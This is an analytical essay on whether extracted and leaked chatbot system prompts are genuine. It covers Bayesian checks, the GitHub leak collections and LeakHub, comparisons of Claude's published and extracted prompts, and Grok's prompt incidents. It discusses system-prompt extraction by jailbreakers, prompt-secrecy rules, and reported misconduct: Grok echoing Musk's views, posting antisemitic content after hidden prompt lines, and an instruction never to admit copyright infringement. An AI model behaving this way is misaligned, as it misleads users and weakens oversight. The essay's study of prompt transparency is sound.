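The next step is to ask how likely this agreement was in each case. Say it was 0.9 for a genuine prompt, because models copy well but sometimes slip or refuse. It would also be 0.9 for a decoy or a copy, for the same reason. For an invented prompt it might be 0.1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating probabilities on new evidence, says to multiply each starting probability by the chance of agreement and then divide by the total:

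| Explanation | Before | Chance of agreement | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 80% | 0.9 | 0.720 | 92% |
| Invented | 15% | 0.1 | 0.015 | 2% |
| Decoy or copied | 5% | 0.9 | 0.045 | 6% |

The products add up to 0.78, so the chance that the prompt is genuine is now 0.72 / 0.78, or about 92%. The numbers are only illustrative, but the pattern doesn't depend on them much. Agreement has nearly ruled out an invented prompt, but it doesn't help distinguish a genuine prompt from a decoy or a copy. A genuine prompt is still 16 times as likely as a decoy or copy, as it was at the start.

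A second successful check would raise the chance that the prompt is genuine to about 94%, but repeating the check more times could not raise it much further, because decoys and copies would pass too.

A 0.1 chance that an invented prompt would agree is reasonable when the text is long and has odd details, but much too low for a vague description of a helpful and harmless assistant. If the chance were 0.6, the check would raise the probability of a genuine prompt only from 80% to 84%, and the chance of invention would still be about 11%. Many of the successes in *Just Ask* are probably closer to the vague case.

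Odd details can help show that an extracted prompt is real. When someone extracted a hidden GPT-5 prompt that set the model's "oververbosity", Willison searched GitHub for "desired oververbosity" and found that a similar prompt had leaked from ChatGPT before. Two models are very unlikely to invent that word independently. But the earlier leaks were public, so GPT-5 could have learned the phrase from them. The match is therefore stronger evidence against invention than against copying.

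### Grok 4 Heavy

This problem arose with Grok 4 Heavy, the expensive version of Grok, which at first would not show its prompt. In Willison's *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* (2025), an anonymous user responds to the refusal by asking whether the prompt contains explicit instructions not to reveal it, and Heavy answers "Yes." That answer is weak evidence of such instructions, since the question suggested it and chatbots tend to agree with their users.

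Another user asked for different formatting and got text that introduced the model as Grok and then listed its abilities, such as analyzing posts on X. This looked like a successful extraction.

But Willison suspected Heavy might have copied the ordinary Grok 4 prompt from the web. Heavy doesn't show how it arrives at its answers, so he concluded it was impossible to tell.

His suspicion became more plausible three days later, when xAI said that Grok 4 had been looking itself up online. It had searched the web when asked for its surname, and picked up a viral meme in which it called itself "MechaHitler". When asked for its opinion, it had searched for what xAI or Elon Musk had said. xAI then added an instruction that Grok should not trust outside sources about its identity and should avoid searching for them. This shows that Grok 4 was capable of searching for information about itself, but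 doesn't prove that Heavy did so when the user asked for its prompt.

Repeating the extraction would not have shown whether the prompt was real, because users with different tricks could all have received the same text from the same web page. Comparing the extracted text with xAI's GitHub files would not have helped either, because a copy of the published prompt would match perfectly.

Genuine extractions from Heavy might have differed from one another. A Hacker News commenter suggested that Heavy could consist of several agents, each with its own instructions. The commenter had run into this with Jules, Google's coding agent, and was still not sure which instructions belonged to the main agent and which to its helpers. If Heavy worked the same way, comparing extractions for consistency could have made real prompts look invented.

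A better test would have been to repeat the request with web search turned off, if the product allowed it, or to look for details that were not online, such as instructions specific to Heavy. The date test on GPT-5 was convincing for a similar reason. The model could not have learned that day's date in training.

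## How reliable are the public collections of leaked prompts?

Most people who want to read a chatbot's hidden prompt look it up instead of extracting it themselves. Volunteers post the prompts of chatbots, coding tools and other AI products in several public collections on GitHub. Researchers use these collections too. Lin and colleagues took all 88 prompts in their audit, AISPA, from six such collections.

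The collections are useful because they keep old prompts after companies replace them and cover companies that don't publish their own. But their users rely on a stranger's extraction, often without knowing when or how the stranger did it. Most of the text is probably real, but it is harder to establish whether an entry is complete and which date and product it belongs to.

### Who runs the collections

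The most popular collection, x1xhlol/system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools, specializes in coding tools and agents, such as Cursor, Devin and Replit. In mid-November 2026 it had about 144,700 GitHub stars, which work much like bookmarks, according to Trendshift's *x1xhlol/system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools* (2026). Its popularity is weak evidence of good upkeep, though. Over the previous 61 days, the owner had accepted only one pull request, a change proposed by another user.

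The asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks collection covers the big chatbots and seems more current. Context Awesome's *system_prompts_leaks*, an index of its contents, lists four additions dated between 3 and 9 October 2026, including prompts for OpenAI's Dots and Meta's Muse agent. Trendshift's *asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks* (2026) counts 22 contributors but only three accepted pull requests in September and October, one on 5 October and two on 29 October. The owner therefore probably added most of the new prompts directly, so the collection may be closer to one person's work than the number of contributors suggests.

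*CL4R1T4S* belongs to Pliny, a pseudonymous figure known for getting chatbots to break their rules, and is part archive and part campaign. In it, Pliny (2025) tells readers that an AI whose system prompt they don't know is not "a neutral intelligence".

TheBigPromptLibrary and LouisShark's collection are older; both date from November 2023. The dontriskit collection is partly a guide to writing prompts, and its front page is an essay with case studies.

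| Collection | Main contents | Stars | Prompts in the AISPA audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| x1xhlol/system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools | Coding tools and agents | 144,700 | 24 |
| asgeirtj/system_prompts_leaks | Major chatbots and their tools | 70,500 | 14 |
| elder-plinius/CL4R1T4S | Chatbots and agents | 51,600 | 9 |
| LouisShark/chatgpt_system_prompt | GPT prompts and notes on leaking | 10,800 | 7 |
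| dontriskit/awesome-ai-system-prompts | Agent prompts, with a writing guide | 6,300 | 6 |
| 0xeb/TheBigPromptLibrary | Mixed prompts and instructions | 5,100 | 28 |

The star counts are from October or November 2026, except for TheBigPromptLibrary's, which is from mid-2026. That library has the fewest stars but supplied the most prompts to the audit. It may also be dormant, since Good First Issue's *0xeb/TheBigPromptLibrary* lists its last change as 21 February 2026. Vibed Lab's *dontriskit/awesome-ai-system-prompts* lists the dontriskit collection's last change as 20 February.

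The audit did not cover at least one other large collection, jujumilk3's. According to Star History's *jujumilk3/leaked-system-prompts* (2026), it has about 15,000 stars and has been running since May 2023, longer than any of the six whose starting dates are known.

Some people who run these collections have a financial interest in leaks. In *system-prompts-and-models-of-ai-tools*, x1xhlol (2025) asks for donations and advertises their own company, ZeroLeaks, which looks for leaks in startups' AI products. Someone who sells protection against leaks has a reason to make them look common and dangerous. This doesn't mean the prompts are fake, and getting caught publishing fakes would hurt the business.

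Look-alike collections are another risk. At least two smaller collections repeat a larger one's description word for word. Ecosyste.ms' *reis428/system_prompts_leaks* shows a third that has the same name as asgeirtj's but is described as an application to download, and its help-page link leads to a zip file. Prompt collections are text, so reading one doesn't require installing anything.

### What an entry records

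Anyone with a GitHub account can propose an entry. Pliny asks contributors for the model's name and version, and for the extraction date "if known". Notes on the context are optional, and Pliny doesn't ask how the contributor got the text.

*Contributing to the Collection*, the guidelines for asgeirtj's system_prompts_leaks, requests more information, including the extraction date, model, interface (such as the website or the API) and account type. Contributors need to describe their method only if it is notable. They also tick a box to say they have verified the prompt's accuracy. The maintainers then "attempt to verify accuracy", but the guidelines don't explain how. The guidelines may be machine-written, so they are better evidence of what the project asks for than of what its owner checks.

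AI System Prompts Collection, the documentation site for x1xhlol's collection, promises only a best effort at verification. It tells readers to validate the text themselves if accuracy is critical, which most have no means of doing.

If an entry is labeled only "Claude" and contains a sentence that Anthropic didn't publish, a reader can't tell whether Anthropic left the sentence out of the published prompt, removed it the week before, or used it in a different product.

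Two files in CL4R1T4S show how much entries vary. *Create Claude_Sonnet_3.7_New.txt* (elder-plinius) added a 218-line file that opens with prompt text. Its name and opening lines give no date or extraction method, and "New" stopped being informative as soon as Anthropic changed the prompt again. By contrast, *ChatGPT o3 o4 mini 04 16 2025* (elder-plinius, 2025) has the date in its file name. The prompt also contains the line "Current date: 2025-04-16", which the server presumably filled in when the conversation began.

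GitHub's change history can partly make up for a missing date. It shows when someone uploaded a file, so the extraction can't have happened later than that. It could have happened months earlier, though, especially if the file came from somewhere else.

### How the collections check authenticity

The maintainers told Lin and colleagues that they check prompts by repeating an extraction in separate chat sessions, to rule out a hallucination, and by considering whether the text is internally consistent and plausible for the product. Repeating the extraction works against invented prompts but not against decoys. The second check relies on the maintainer's judgment of what a real prompt looks like, and a decoy would be written to look real.

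The asgeirtj project, system_prompts_leaks, makes a partly weak case that its prompts are genuine. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* argues that companies rarely comment on the prompts' accuracy, "suggesting they're real", but a company might ignore a fake for the same reasons it ignores a genuine leak. The project also reports that no major company has issued a copyright takedown. This isn't evidence of authenticity either. A takedown would have been better evidence, because the company would have been claiming the text as its own.

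The caveats on the same page are more convincing. They are that very long prompts may be cut off, that processing on the server may not be visible, and that a company might detect an extraction and return altered text.

LeakHub, a platform linked to CL4R1T4S, tries to make verification more systematic. It marks a leak as verified when at least two users submit texts that are at least 85% similar. One of its similarity measures is Levenshtein distance, the number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one text into the other. The first person to submit a leak that others verify earns 100 points, and each person who verifies it earns 50.

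This rewards people for confirming leaks, but the software compares only the texts and the accounts. Someone could find a prompt in another collection, paste it in and collect 50 points without opening the chatbot. The threshold is also loose for long prompts. Two copies of a 20,000-word prompt could differ by roughly 3,000 words, and the software would still count each as verifying the other.

Text from these collections can also spread before anyone has confirmed it. In May 2025, *An In-Depth Look at Claude's System Prompt* (dzlab, 2025) analyzed a leaked prompt of more than a thousand lines. The article notes that nobody had yet confirmed the leak, but still explains what the text reveals about Claude.

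### Comparing one collection with another

Lin and colleagues also compared the collections with one another. For each of their 88 prompts, they searched the other five collections for the same product and measured how much the texts overlapped. They used the Sørensen–Dice coefficient, which is twice the amount of matching text divided by the combined length of both texts:

overlap = 2 × matched characters / (length of text A + length of text B)

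Scores range from 0% for texts with nothing in common to 100% for identical texts. When a prompt had several possible counterparts, the researchers kept the highest score.

| Result | Prompts |
|---|---|
| No counterpart in another collection | 38 |
| Counterpart, overlap of 70% or less | 28 |
| Overlap above 70%, up to 90% | 10 |
| Overlap above 90%, below 99% | 4 |
| Overlap of 99% or more | 8 |

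Only 22 of the 88 prompts scored above 70%, so Lin and colleagues are being generous when they say that this confirmed "high overlap". For the 38 prompts without a counterpart, they rely on what the maintainers told them.

But a low score is not good evidence of forgery either, because the coefficient penalizes differences in length. The audit's copy of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt has 102,000 characters, while another collection has a version with 237,000 that includes full descriptions of the model's tools. Suppose the longer text contains every character of the shorter one, in order. The score is then

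2 × 102,000 / (102,000 + 237,000) = 204,000 / 339,000 ≈ 60%

Both files could be perfectly accurate and still score no higher than this. When one text contains all of another, the score can exceed 70% only if the shorter text is more than 54% as long as the longer one, and 90% only if it is more than 82% as long.

The coefficient would therefore be a bad way to compare a published prompt with a leaked one. If a leaked Claude prompt of average length (20,215 words) contained every word of an official one of average length (3,080 words), the score would be only about 26%. A better measure is the share of the shorter text that appears in the longer one, which here would be 100%.

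Differences in date also lower the scores. GPT-5's prompt scored 26.1% because the other collection's version came from a different day and had different tools switched on. In a few cases the closest counterpart was for a different model, as when the researchers matched Grok-1 with Grok-2. These explanations are plausible, but a partly invented prompt could also score low, so someone has to read both texts to find out which explanation is right.

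As with extraction scores, a high similarity score can hide important differences. If one copy of a 30,000-character prompt had an extra 150-character instruction, the two copies would still score almost 99.8%, well within the audit's near-identical group.

### When a match may be a copy

A close match between files in two collections is strong evidence that nobody fabricated the prompt only if the files come from separate extractions. Anyone can copy a file from one collection to another in seconds, and the licenses allow it. The asgeirtj collection's license, Creative Commons Zero, doesn't require credit. Lin and colleagues nevertheless treat the six collections as independently maintained, and argue that high overlap between them shows that nobody fabricated the prompts.

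At least two of the six collections appear to share an origin. Ecosyste.ms, a catalog of open-source projects, lists LouisShark's collection as the source of TheBigPromptLibrary, which was once also named chatgpt_system_prompt. LouisShark's collection dates from 1 November 2023, according to Ecosyste.ms' *louisshark/chatgpt_system_prompt*, and TheBigPromptLibrary dates from 24 November. Together, the two supplied 35 of the audit's 88 prompts.

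The library's owner may well have gathered many of its later entries separately rather than copied them. But a match between these two collections is still weaker evidence than a match between unrelated ones, and Lin and colleagues don't say how many of the eight near-identical matches came from this pair.

Readers can sometimes detect copying from details that should differ between extractions. A prompt often contains the current date, so extractions made on different days should show different dates. If two collections have the same text but different dates, they probably come from separate extractions. If they share the same date, typing error and odd line break, one was probably copied from the other, or both from the same social media post. The overlap score barely reflects these details because they affect only a few characters.

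The six collections also contain prompts that companies disclosed publicly, alongside the leaked ones. If a contributor pastes in the prompt that xAI posted on GitHub, any later comparison of that entry with xAI's page will be circular. Readers can't tell this from the entry if it doesn't record how the text was obtained.

### What the collections leave out

Lin and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully verify whether the prompts they studied are the exact versions in use. They extracted none of the prompts themselves, and companies may have changed them since the leaks. They describe their findings as a snapshot of practice when the prompts leaked. They propose that companies submit prompts confidentially to independent auditors, which would avoid some of these problems.

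The public collections probably contain too many products whose prompts are easy to extract or whose users are technically minded, and too few with strong protection. It is hard to tell which way this selection bias skews the results, because a company that guards its prompt well may have something to hide or may just be careful in general.

The sample also covers fewer than 88 separate products. Its 37 general-purpose chatbots come from only 13 named product lines, including Claude, ChatGPT and Grok, so many must be different versions or modes of the same chatbot. Business versions are probably scarce because, under the asgeirtj guidelines, contributors may not submit prompts from private or enterprise systems without permission. The collection may therefore be of little use to someone who wants to check the chatbot they use at work.

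Uneven extraction may even affect the audit's findings about what prompts contain. Lin and colleagues found that from 2024 to 2025 the average prompt grew from about 9,000 characters to more than 30,000, and the average number of instructions protecting users rose from 15 to 38. Companies have almost certainly been writing longer prompts, but collectors may also have become better at extracting the whole text or more likely to include tool descriptions. Two versions of the Claude Opus 4.6 prompt are in circulation, one more than twice as long as the other, so the choice of file alone could change the prompt's apparent length and the number of instructions an auditor finds.

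## What has comparison shown about Claude's published prompts?

Anthropic's prompts are the easiest to check against extracted text, because the company dates each version and people post extractions of new Claude models within hours of release. Comparisons so far mostly show that the published text is authentic but omits large parts of the full prompt. How much a comparison proves depends on how carefully it is done, since a careless one can turn up alarming but meaningless differences and miss important ones.

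### How to compare two prompts

The published and extracted prompts have to belong to the same product, model and date. With Claude, the model that answers may not be the one the user chose. Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), the Indonesian edition of a page whose prompt text is in English, includes a note that safeguards redirect some queries from Fable models to Opus 5. Anthropic says this happens in under 5% of sessions on average. If it happened during an extraction, a user who had chosen Fable would get Opus 5's prompt, which would not match the one published for Fable.

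An extracted prompt should be compared with the published prompt as it stood on the day of the extraction. Simon Willison keeps an archive that makes that text easy to find. *Claude system prompts as a git timeline* (Willison, 2026) describes the first version of the archive, which split Anthropic's single page into a file for each model and recorded the changes in Git, a system for tracking edits. In September 2026 he replaced it with a better one, the GitHub repository simonw/claude-system-prompts, which checks Anthropic's pages once a day.

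The repository has a file for each model family, which shows what changed between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. It also has a file for each model, which shows changes Anthropic made without releasing a new model. Opus 4's prompt changed twice this way. An OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, summarizes each change. Willison chose it partly because it is cheap, but mainly because he doesn't trust Claude to summarize its own system prompts.

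Willison backdated the older entries to match the dates on Anthropic's pages, so the archive is a good record of what Anthropic published but can't show when the servers began using each text. For example, Anthropic's Opus 5 entry for 9 November 2026 has a paragraph on helping people decide how to vote that the 30 October entry lacks. The US midterm elections were on 3 November, so Anthropic may have been thinking of later elections, or the servers may have been using the paragraph before the vote. A prompt extracted during election week would help show which explanation is right.

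The next step is to fill in the template variables, such as replacing the current date placeholder with the date of the extraction. The slow part is lining up the two texts sentence by sentence and looking for a reason for every difference. Most differences belong to one of six types.

| Type | How to recognize it |
|---|---|
| Variable | One text has a placeholder where the other has a date or some other value |
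| Missing layer | A whole block, such as search or memory instructions, appears only in the live prompt |
| Later update | Another dated version of the published prompt has the same difference |
| Other product | The wording fits a different app, model or setting |
| Extraction error | The difference disappears when someone repeats the extraction, or one text just paraphrases the other |
| Unexplained omission | The live prompt has an instruction that the published one lacks, and no other type fits |

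An unexplained omission is the most worrying type, but people can only call an omission unexplained after checking the dates and settings and ruling out other explanations.

An overall similarity score can't replace this work. If a live prompt has 2,000 words and the published version omits one 80-word passage, the published text still covers 96% of the prompt. But 80 words are enough to make a chatbot praise its owner, play down a product's faults and conceal both instructions.

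### Claude 3 Sonnet in March 2024

Zhang and colleagues made the first documented comparison for Claude, using Claude 3 Sonnet. They compared the prompt they extracted with one that Amanda Askell, a philosopher at Anthropic, had posted on Twitter as a system prompt for Claude 3. The extracted prompt lacked three sentences of the posted one and had one extra. The posted prompt contained the date 4 March 2024, and the researchers extracted theirs on 13 March.

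Zhang and colleagues call the two texts "quite similar", but that overstates the match. The three missing sentences make up 86 of the posted prompt's roughly 210 words, or 41%. The French extraction also lacks a clause that lets Claude mention its knowledge cutoff when relevant, though the researchers don't count it. Even if everything else had matched, the extraction would have recovered at most 59% of the posted text, far below the 90% the researchers required for an approximate match.

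All three missing sentences concern contested subjects. One asks Claude to help people express widely held views even if it disagrees with them. Another rules out stereotyping, including of majority groups, and the third covers controversial topics in general. The extra sentence says that Claude can't open links or videos.

The layout supports the researchers' explanation that the prompt was updated in between. The missing sentences were next to one another in the posted prompt, and the extra sentence, a rule about links, appears in their place, which looks like a deliberate edit. A model that lost text while translating would be more likely to drop scattered phrases, and lost text would not explain the added rule.

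But the layout would look the same if Anthropic had given Sonnet a different prompt from the one Askell posted. Claude 3 came in three sizes, and the researchers describe her text only as a version of Claude 3's prompt. The wording also differs outside the missing block. The posted prompt refers back to "the above date", while the extraction repeats the full date and combines two sentences that are separate in the post. Translation might explain some of this, but someone just adding a line about links would have had little reason to rewrite the sentence about dates. Prompts for two different models could easily differ in small ways throughout, so a separate prompt for Sonnet seems at least as likely as an update.

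Anthropic's archive can't settle this because, as Willison notes, it goes back only to July 2024, four months after the test. The July entries could at least show whether the Claude 3 models had different prompts by then.

On either explanation, the posted text was inaccurate for Sonnet on 13 March, because it included instructions about controversial topics that Sonnet apparently lacked. Askell's post was a one-off from before Anthropic began publishing prompts regularly, so the error isn't a serious mark against the company.

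### The unpublished tool instructions

Once Anthropic was publishing its prompts regularly, outsiders found that the main problem was what it left out. In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt*, Willison (2025) compared the published prompts for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 with a full copy that Pliny had obtained. The leaked copy started with the same material as the published prompt, then continued with tool instructions that Anthropic had not published.

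The search instructions alone came to 6,471 tokens. Other blocks covered how to think between tool calls, build the small apps that Anthropic calls artifacts, and follow a user's chosen writing style.

Much of the text in the tool instructions was technical, but the search instructions also contained policy. They limited Claude to one short quotation per response and included the line "Never apologize or admit to any copyright infringement", on the grounds that Claude is not a lawyer. That line may be sensible advice for a chatbot, but it also protects Anthropic in disputes with copyright holders, and people read system prompts to find instructions like this.

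Since at least May 2025, the search instructions had also required Claude to decline any request for song lyrics, at least in chats with search on. Sixteen months later, a long passage forbidding lyrics appeared in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), the German edition of the page for that model. Someone who read only the published prompts would have thought the rule was new. Willison noticed that the passage appeared within days of news that music publishers were suing Anthropic, and doubted this was a coincidence. He may be right that the lawsuit explains the timing and the stricter wording.

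Anthropic had still not published the tool descriptions in April 2026. Willison asked Opus 4.7 for exact copies of its tool descriptions and got a list of 23 tools, including ones for weather, sports data and recipes. He thinks these descriptions are arguably more important than the published text for people who want to get the most out of Claude.

### Comparisons with matching dates

A team at a company called ZEP made the most systematic comparison so far. It extracted the prompts of three models on claude.ai and compared them with those on Anthropic's pages. zep-us' *Claude System Prompt* reports the results, and zep-us' *Claude System Prompt Extraction*, a set of slides about the same work, gives the dates of each pair of prompts.

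| Model | Published text | Extraction | Days apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.5 | 19 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 57 |
| Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 15 January 2026 | 52 |
| Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 6 February 2026 | 1 |

For all three models, the sections on refusals, tone, user wellbeing and political even-handedness were identical in both texts. Most differences were in the sections on Anthropic's products and Claude's knowledge cutoff. For example, the published prompts gave fixed addresses for support pages, while the extracted ones for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 had Claude search the web when people asked about products.

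Updates could explain some of the differences for Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, since the texts are more than seven weeks apart. Anthropic's new prompt for a related model, Haiku 4.5, is dated three days after the January extractions. But updates are an unlikely explanation for Opus 4.6, where the texts were one day apart and differed in the same two sections.

The web search setting explains more of the differences. Anthropic describes its published text as a version for some chats with web search turned off, while zep-us evidently extracted prompts from chats with search on. This would account for the oddest difference, a passage on the 2024 US election that appears in the published Opus 4.6 prompt but not in the extracted one. The extracted prompt had Claude search before answering questions about current officeholders, so the passage was less necessary.

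The published Sonnet 4.5 prompt includes a sentence telling Claude to mention that it isn't a lawyer or financial advisor, but the extracted prompt doesn't. The cause is still unclear, though an update or an extraction error seems likely because the corresponding sections matched for both Opus models.

The team's copy of the Opus 4.6 prompt is about 162,000 characters long, which is longer than one version in the public collections and shorter than the other. So it is unclear how long the full prompt was, or whether there was a single full prompt.

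Fable 5 allows an even closer comparison. Anthropic's *Системные подсказки Claude Fable 5* (2026), the Russian edition of that model's page, has the published prompt for 9 June 2026, again in English. A user posted an extraction with the same date, *Claude System Prompt (claude.ai chat interface)* (2026). It carries a warning that the content is unverified, but its passages on products and advertising agree with a second copy in *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*. These are the main differences between the published and extracted texts:

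| Subject | Published prompt | Extracted prompt | Likely type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current date | A placeholder | Tuesday, June 09, 2026 | Variable |
| How to use Anthropic's products | Claude doesn't know and gives a support address | Claude searches Anthropic's documentation | Other setting (search on) |
| Events after the knowledge cutoff | Claude often can't know and suggests web search | Claude searches without asking | Other setting (search on) |
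| Advertising | Nothing | Anthropic's products have no ads, and Claude should look up the policy | Probably other setting |
| Automatic reminders from Anthropic | Longer wording | Shorter wording with the same meaning | Probably extraction error |
| Memory | Nothing | Instructions for using memories of past chats | Missing layer |

The long sections on child safety, mental health and political topics match almost word for word.

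None of these differences is clearly an unexplained omission. The advertising paragraph comes closest, because most of it would make as much sense with search off. But it describes a policy that Anthropic has announced publicly, so Anthropic would have little reason to hide it.

The memory instructions matter more to users. They have Claude respond as if it "inherently knows" things from past conversations, as a colleague would, without describing how it retrieved them. A user who wonders why Claude doesn't mention using stored information would not find the reason in the published prompt.

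The model is unlikely to have copied the text from Anthropic's page or learned it in training, either of which would make the match weak evidence. The prompt puts the end of Fable 5's reliable knowledge at January 2026, more than four months before Anthropic published the text. The extraction also differs from the page in its wording about products and the cutoff, where a copy would have matched. The zep-us extraction of Opus 4.6 had much the same search instructions four months earlier. Someone could have forged the Fable 5 text by combining these sources, but that would have been a lot of work for a document that reveals nothing scandalous.

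The differences are therefore good evidence that the matching parts are real. But nobody seems to have published the fairest comparison, which would use a prompt extracted from a chat with web search and memory off. The live prompt should then be close to the published one, and any extra instruction would be harder to attribute to those features.

### Rules for ending a conversation

Fable 5.1's published prompt doesn't mention the tool for ending an abusive conversation, although the model recited to Willison a set of rules for using it. Fable 5's published prompt did mention the tool, and the June extraction contains the same passage. If Fable 5.1's account is right, Anthropic removed the rules from the core prompt and put a different version in a layer it doesn't publish, which made the published prompt less complete over the summer.

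Anthropic's Opus 5 entries for 30 October and 9 November don't mention the tool either, though Opus 5 may not have it.

The evidence for this is weaker than for the other missing layers, because Willison didn't obtain the text of the rules and relied on the model's description of its own instructions. Fable 5.1 could have learned about the tool in training, perhaps from Anthropic's public descriptions of it, and then been wrong about where the rules came from. Its account is plausible, though, because it placed the rules among other blocks, such as memory and web search, that also appear in extractions from earlier models.

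Pliny's capture of the Fable 5.1 prompt would allow a better check. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 System Prompt Leak*, a post on the blog of the security company Penligent, Pliny released the 2,195-line file within hours of the model's launch. Penligent describes the file's sections on memory, search, connected tools and file handling, but doesn't mention rules for ending a chat. If the file contains those rules in similar words, this separate extraction would support the model's account.

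Opus 5's published prompt has listed a newer model, Fable 5.2, since 9 November. By early December 2026, nobody appeared to have published a comparison for it.

### False or incomplete?

The evidence suggests that Anthropic's published prompts are incomplete but not false. Since regular publication began, no comparison has clearly shown Anthropic publishing one rule about Claude's conduct while running a contradictory one in the same kind of chat. The published and extracted prompts contain opposite instructions about when to search, but those instructions apply in different settings.

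There is also little sign that Anthropic is trying to hide the rest. Penligent reports that the company doesn't treat extracting Claude's system prompt as a cybersecurity risk and cites its own publication of prompts as a reason. However, zep-us found that Claude firmly declined a direct request for its prompt in incognito mode, where it had no stored memories of the user.

Anthropic describes the published texts only as core prompts. That description and the note about web search explain nearly all the gaps, including the missing tool and memory instructions and the different wording about products and the cutoff. But the Fable 5 page calls its text the core prompt without mentioning the search setting or listing what is missing, so someone who opened only that page could reasonably assume it was everything Claude receives.

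A bigger weakness is that Anthropic decides what counts as core. If it did move the rules for ending a conversation into an unpublished layer, readers learned less even though its description of what it publishes remained true. It could do the same with any other rule. The stated scope is therefore a fair defense against a charge of dishonesty, but it doesn't assure readers that the published part includes the most important instructions.

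## Where have Grok's GitHub prompts and its live behavior differed?

Grok's published prompts are harder to judge than Claude's because few people have compared them with extracted text line by line. Most of the evidence comes from public failures, in which Grok posted something alarming, people searched xAI's GitHub repository for an instruction that would explain it, and xAI sometimes gave its own account. The company's statements, the repository and the behavior users saw often suggested different causes.

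According to xAI, Grok's live prompt in July 2025 contained instructions missing from the repository. By mid-2026 the repository was also months out of date. None of the episodes shows that xAI deliberately published a false prompt, though some leave room for suspicion.

### Two unauthorized changes in early 2025

The first known problem came before xAI published any prompts. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes how users in February 2025 asked Grok who spread the most misinformation on X and had it show its reasoning. According to Grok's output, it had an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation".

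The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, confirmed the change. He said an employee had made it thinking it would help, and that xAI reversed it once users reported it. This is unusually good evidence about a live prompt, because users found the instruction and the company then confirmed it.

In May 2025, Grok's bot on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to posts about baseball, animals and taxes. When one user asked whether a claim about a pitcher's pay was accurate, the reply didn't mention baseball. The Future of Life Institute noted in its July 2025 index that Grok also told users its creators had instructed it to accept the genocide claim as real.

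xAI's explanation partly supported what Grok had told users. Neowin's *Criticism leads xAI to open source Grok system prompts* reports that, according to the company, someone made an unauthorized change to the bot's prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May and got around the normal code review. xAI described the change only as directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It didn't say who was responsible.

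xAI promised to stop employees from changing the prompt without review and to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub. The first files appeared about two days after the incident. Neowin called this a first for a frontier AI company, but Anthropic had been publishing Claude's prompts since the previous August.

No one can use the repository to check xAI's account of the May incident, because its history starts after the change. There was also no published prompt at the time to compare with the live one.

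The first published files offered a possible clue to another failure that month. *xAI posts Grok’s behind-the-scenes prompts* reported that the files told Grok to be "extremely skeptical". In mid-May, Grok had said it was "skeptical" of the historical figures for Jews killed in the Holocaust. The instruction may not have caused that reply, but publishing it let anyone examine the possible link.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

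On 4 July 2025, Musk announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. Over that holiday weekend, xAI added two instructions to Grok's published prompt: to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased", and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided it could substantiate them well. News outlets soon reported the change, in articles such as *xAI updated Grok to be more ‘politically incorrect’*.

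On 8 July, the bot on X posted antisemitic comments about Jewish surnames, recommended Adolf Hitler as the person to deal with "anti-white hate", and embraced the name "MechaHitler". xAI switched the bot off that afternoon. Late the same day it removed the "politically incorrect" line from GitHub, according to *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*. To outsiders, the line therefore looked like the obvious cause of the posts, and xAI seemed to have just deleted it.

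Within four days, however, xAI blamed a code update instead. According to the company's statement, reproduced on the web page *Groks instructies*, xAI updated code "upstream" of the bot, meaning code that runs before the model receives its input, at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. The update triggered old code, which added 11 instructions to the prompt. They remained for 16 hours, until xAI disabled the bot at about 3:13 p.m. the next day.

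xAI said it had found the cause through ablations, experiments in which engineers remove one part of a system at a time to see which part matters. It blamed three of the added lines. The first told Grok to tell it like it is and that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its response. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. Together, xAI said, these made the bot go along with hateful posts in a thread instead of refusing or answering responsibly.

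Willison then found that the first of these lines did not appear anywhere in the history of xAI's published prompts. The line is easy to confuse with the published one about political incorrectness. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes deeply for Grok's horrific behavior*, for example, describes the outdated text in words closer to the published line. The related instructions have quite different histories:

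| Instruction | In the repository? | When |
|---|---|---|
| Be "extremely skeptical" | Yes | In the first files, May 2025; also among the lines added by old code in July |
| Treat subjective viewpoints from the media as biased | Yes | Added over the 4 July weekend |
| Don't avoid "politically incorrect" claims if well substantiated | Yes | Added over the 4 July weekend; removed late on 8 July; also in Grok 4's prompt |
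| Don't be afraid to offend "politically correct" people | No | Live for about 16 hours on 7 and 8 July, according to xAI |

xAI's statement isn't a perfect record of the live wording either. As reproduced in *Groks instructies*, it lists the instruction as "You tell like it is" and then quotes it a few paragraphs later as "You tell it like it is". An exact text search for one version would miss the other. That is unlikely to explain why Willison didn't find the line, since someone reading through the history would recognize either version.

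### What the missing text proves

If xAI's account is true, then for 16 hours the bot's published prompt left out the instructions that caused its bad behavior. Everything in the published file could still have been authentic.

That result is strong but narrow. In the Hacker News discussion started by irthomasthomas, Willison wrote that there was evidence the repository did not contain the actual prompt. He was right about the bot on those two days, but xAI said no other Grok service was affected, so the statement is not evidence of a mismatch in the Grok chatbot on xAI's website.

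The result also depends on trusting xAI, which had a reason to prefer this explanation. Running old code by accident was much less embarrassing than deliberately publishing the "politically incorrect" line, which xAI did within days of Musk's promise to change Grok.

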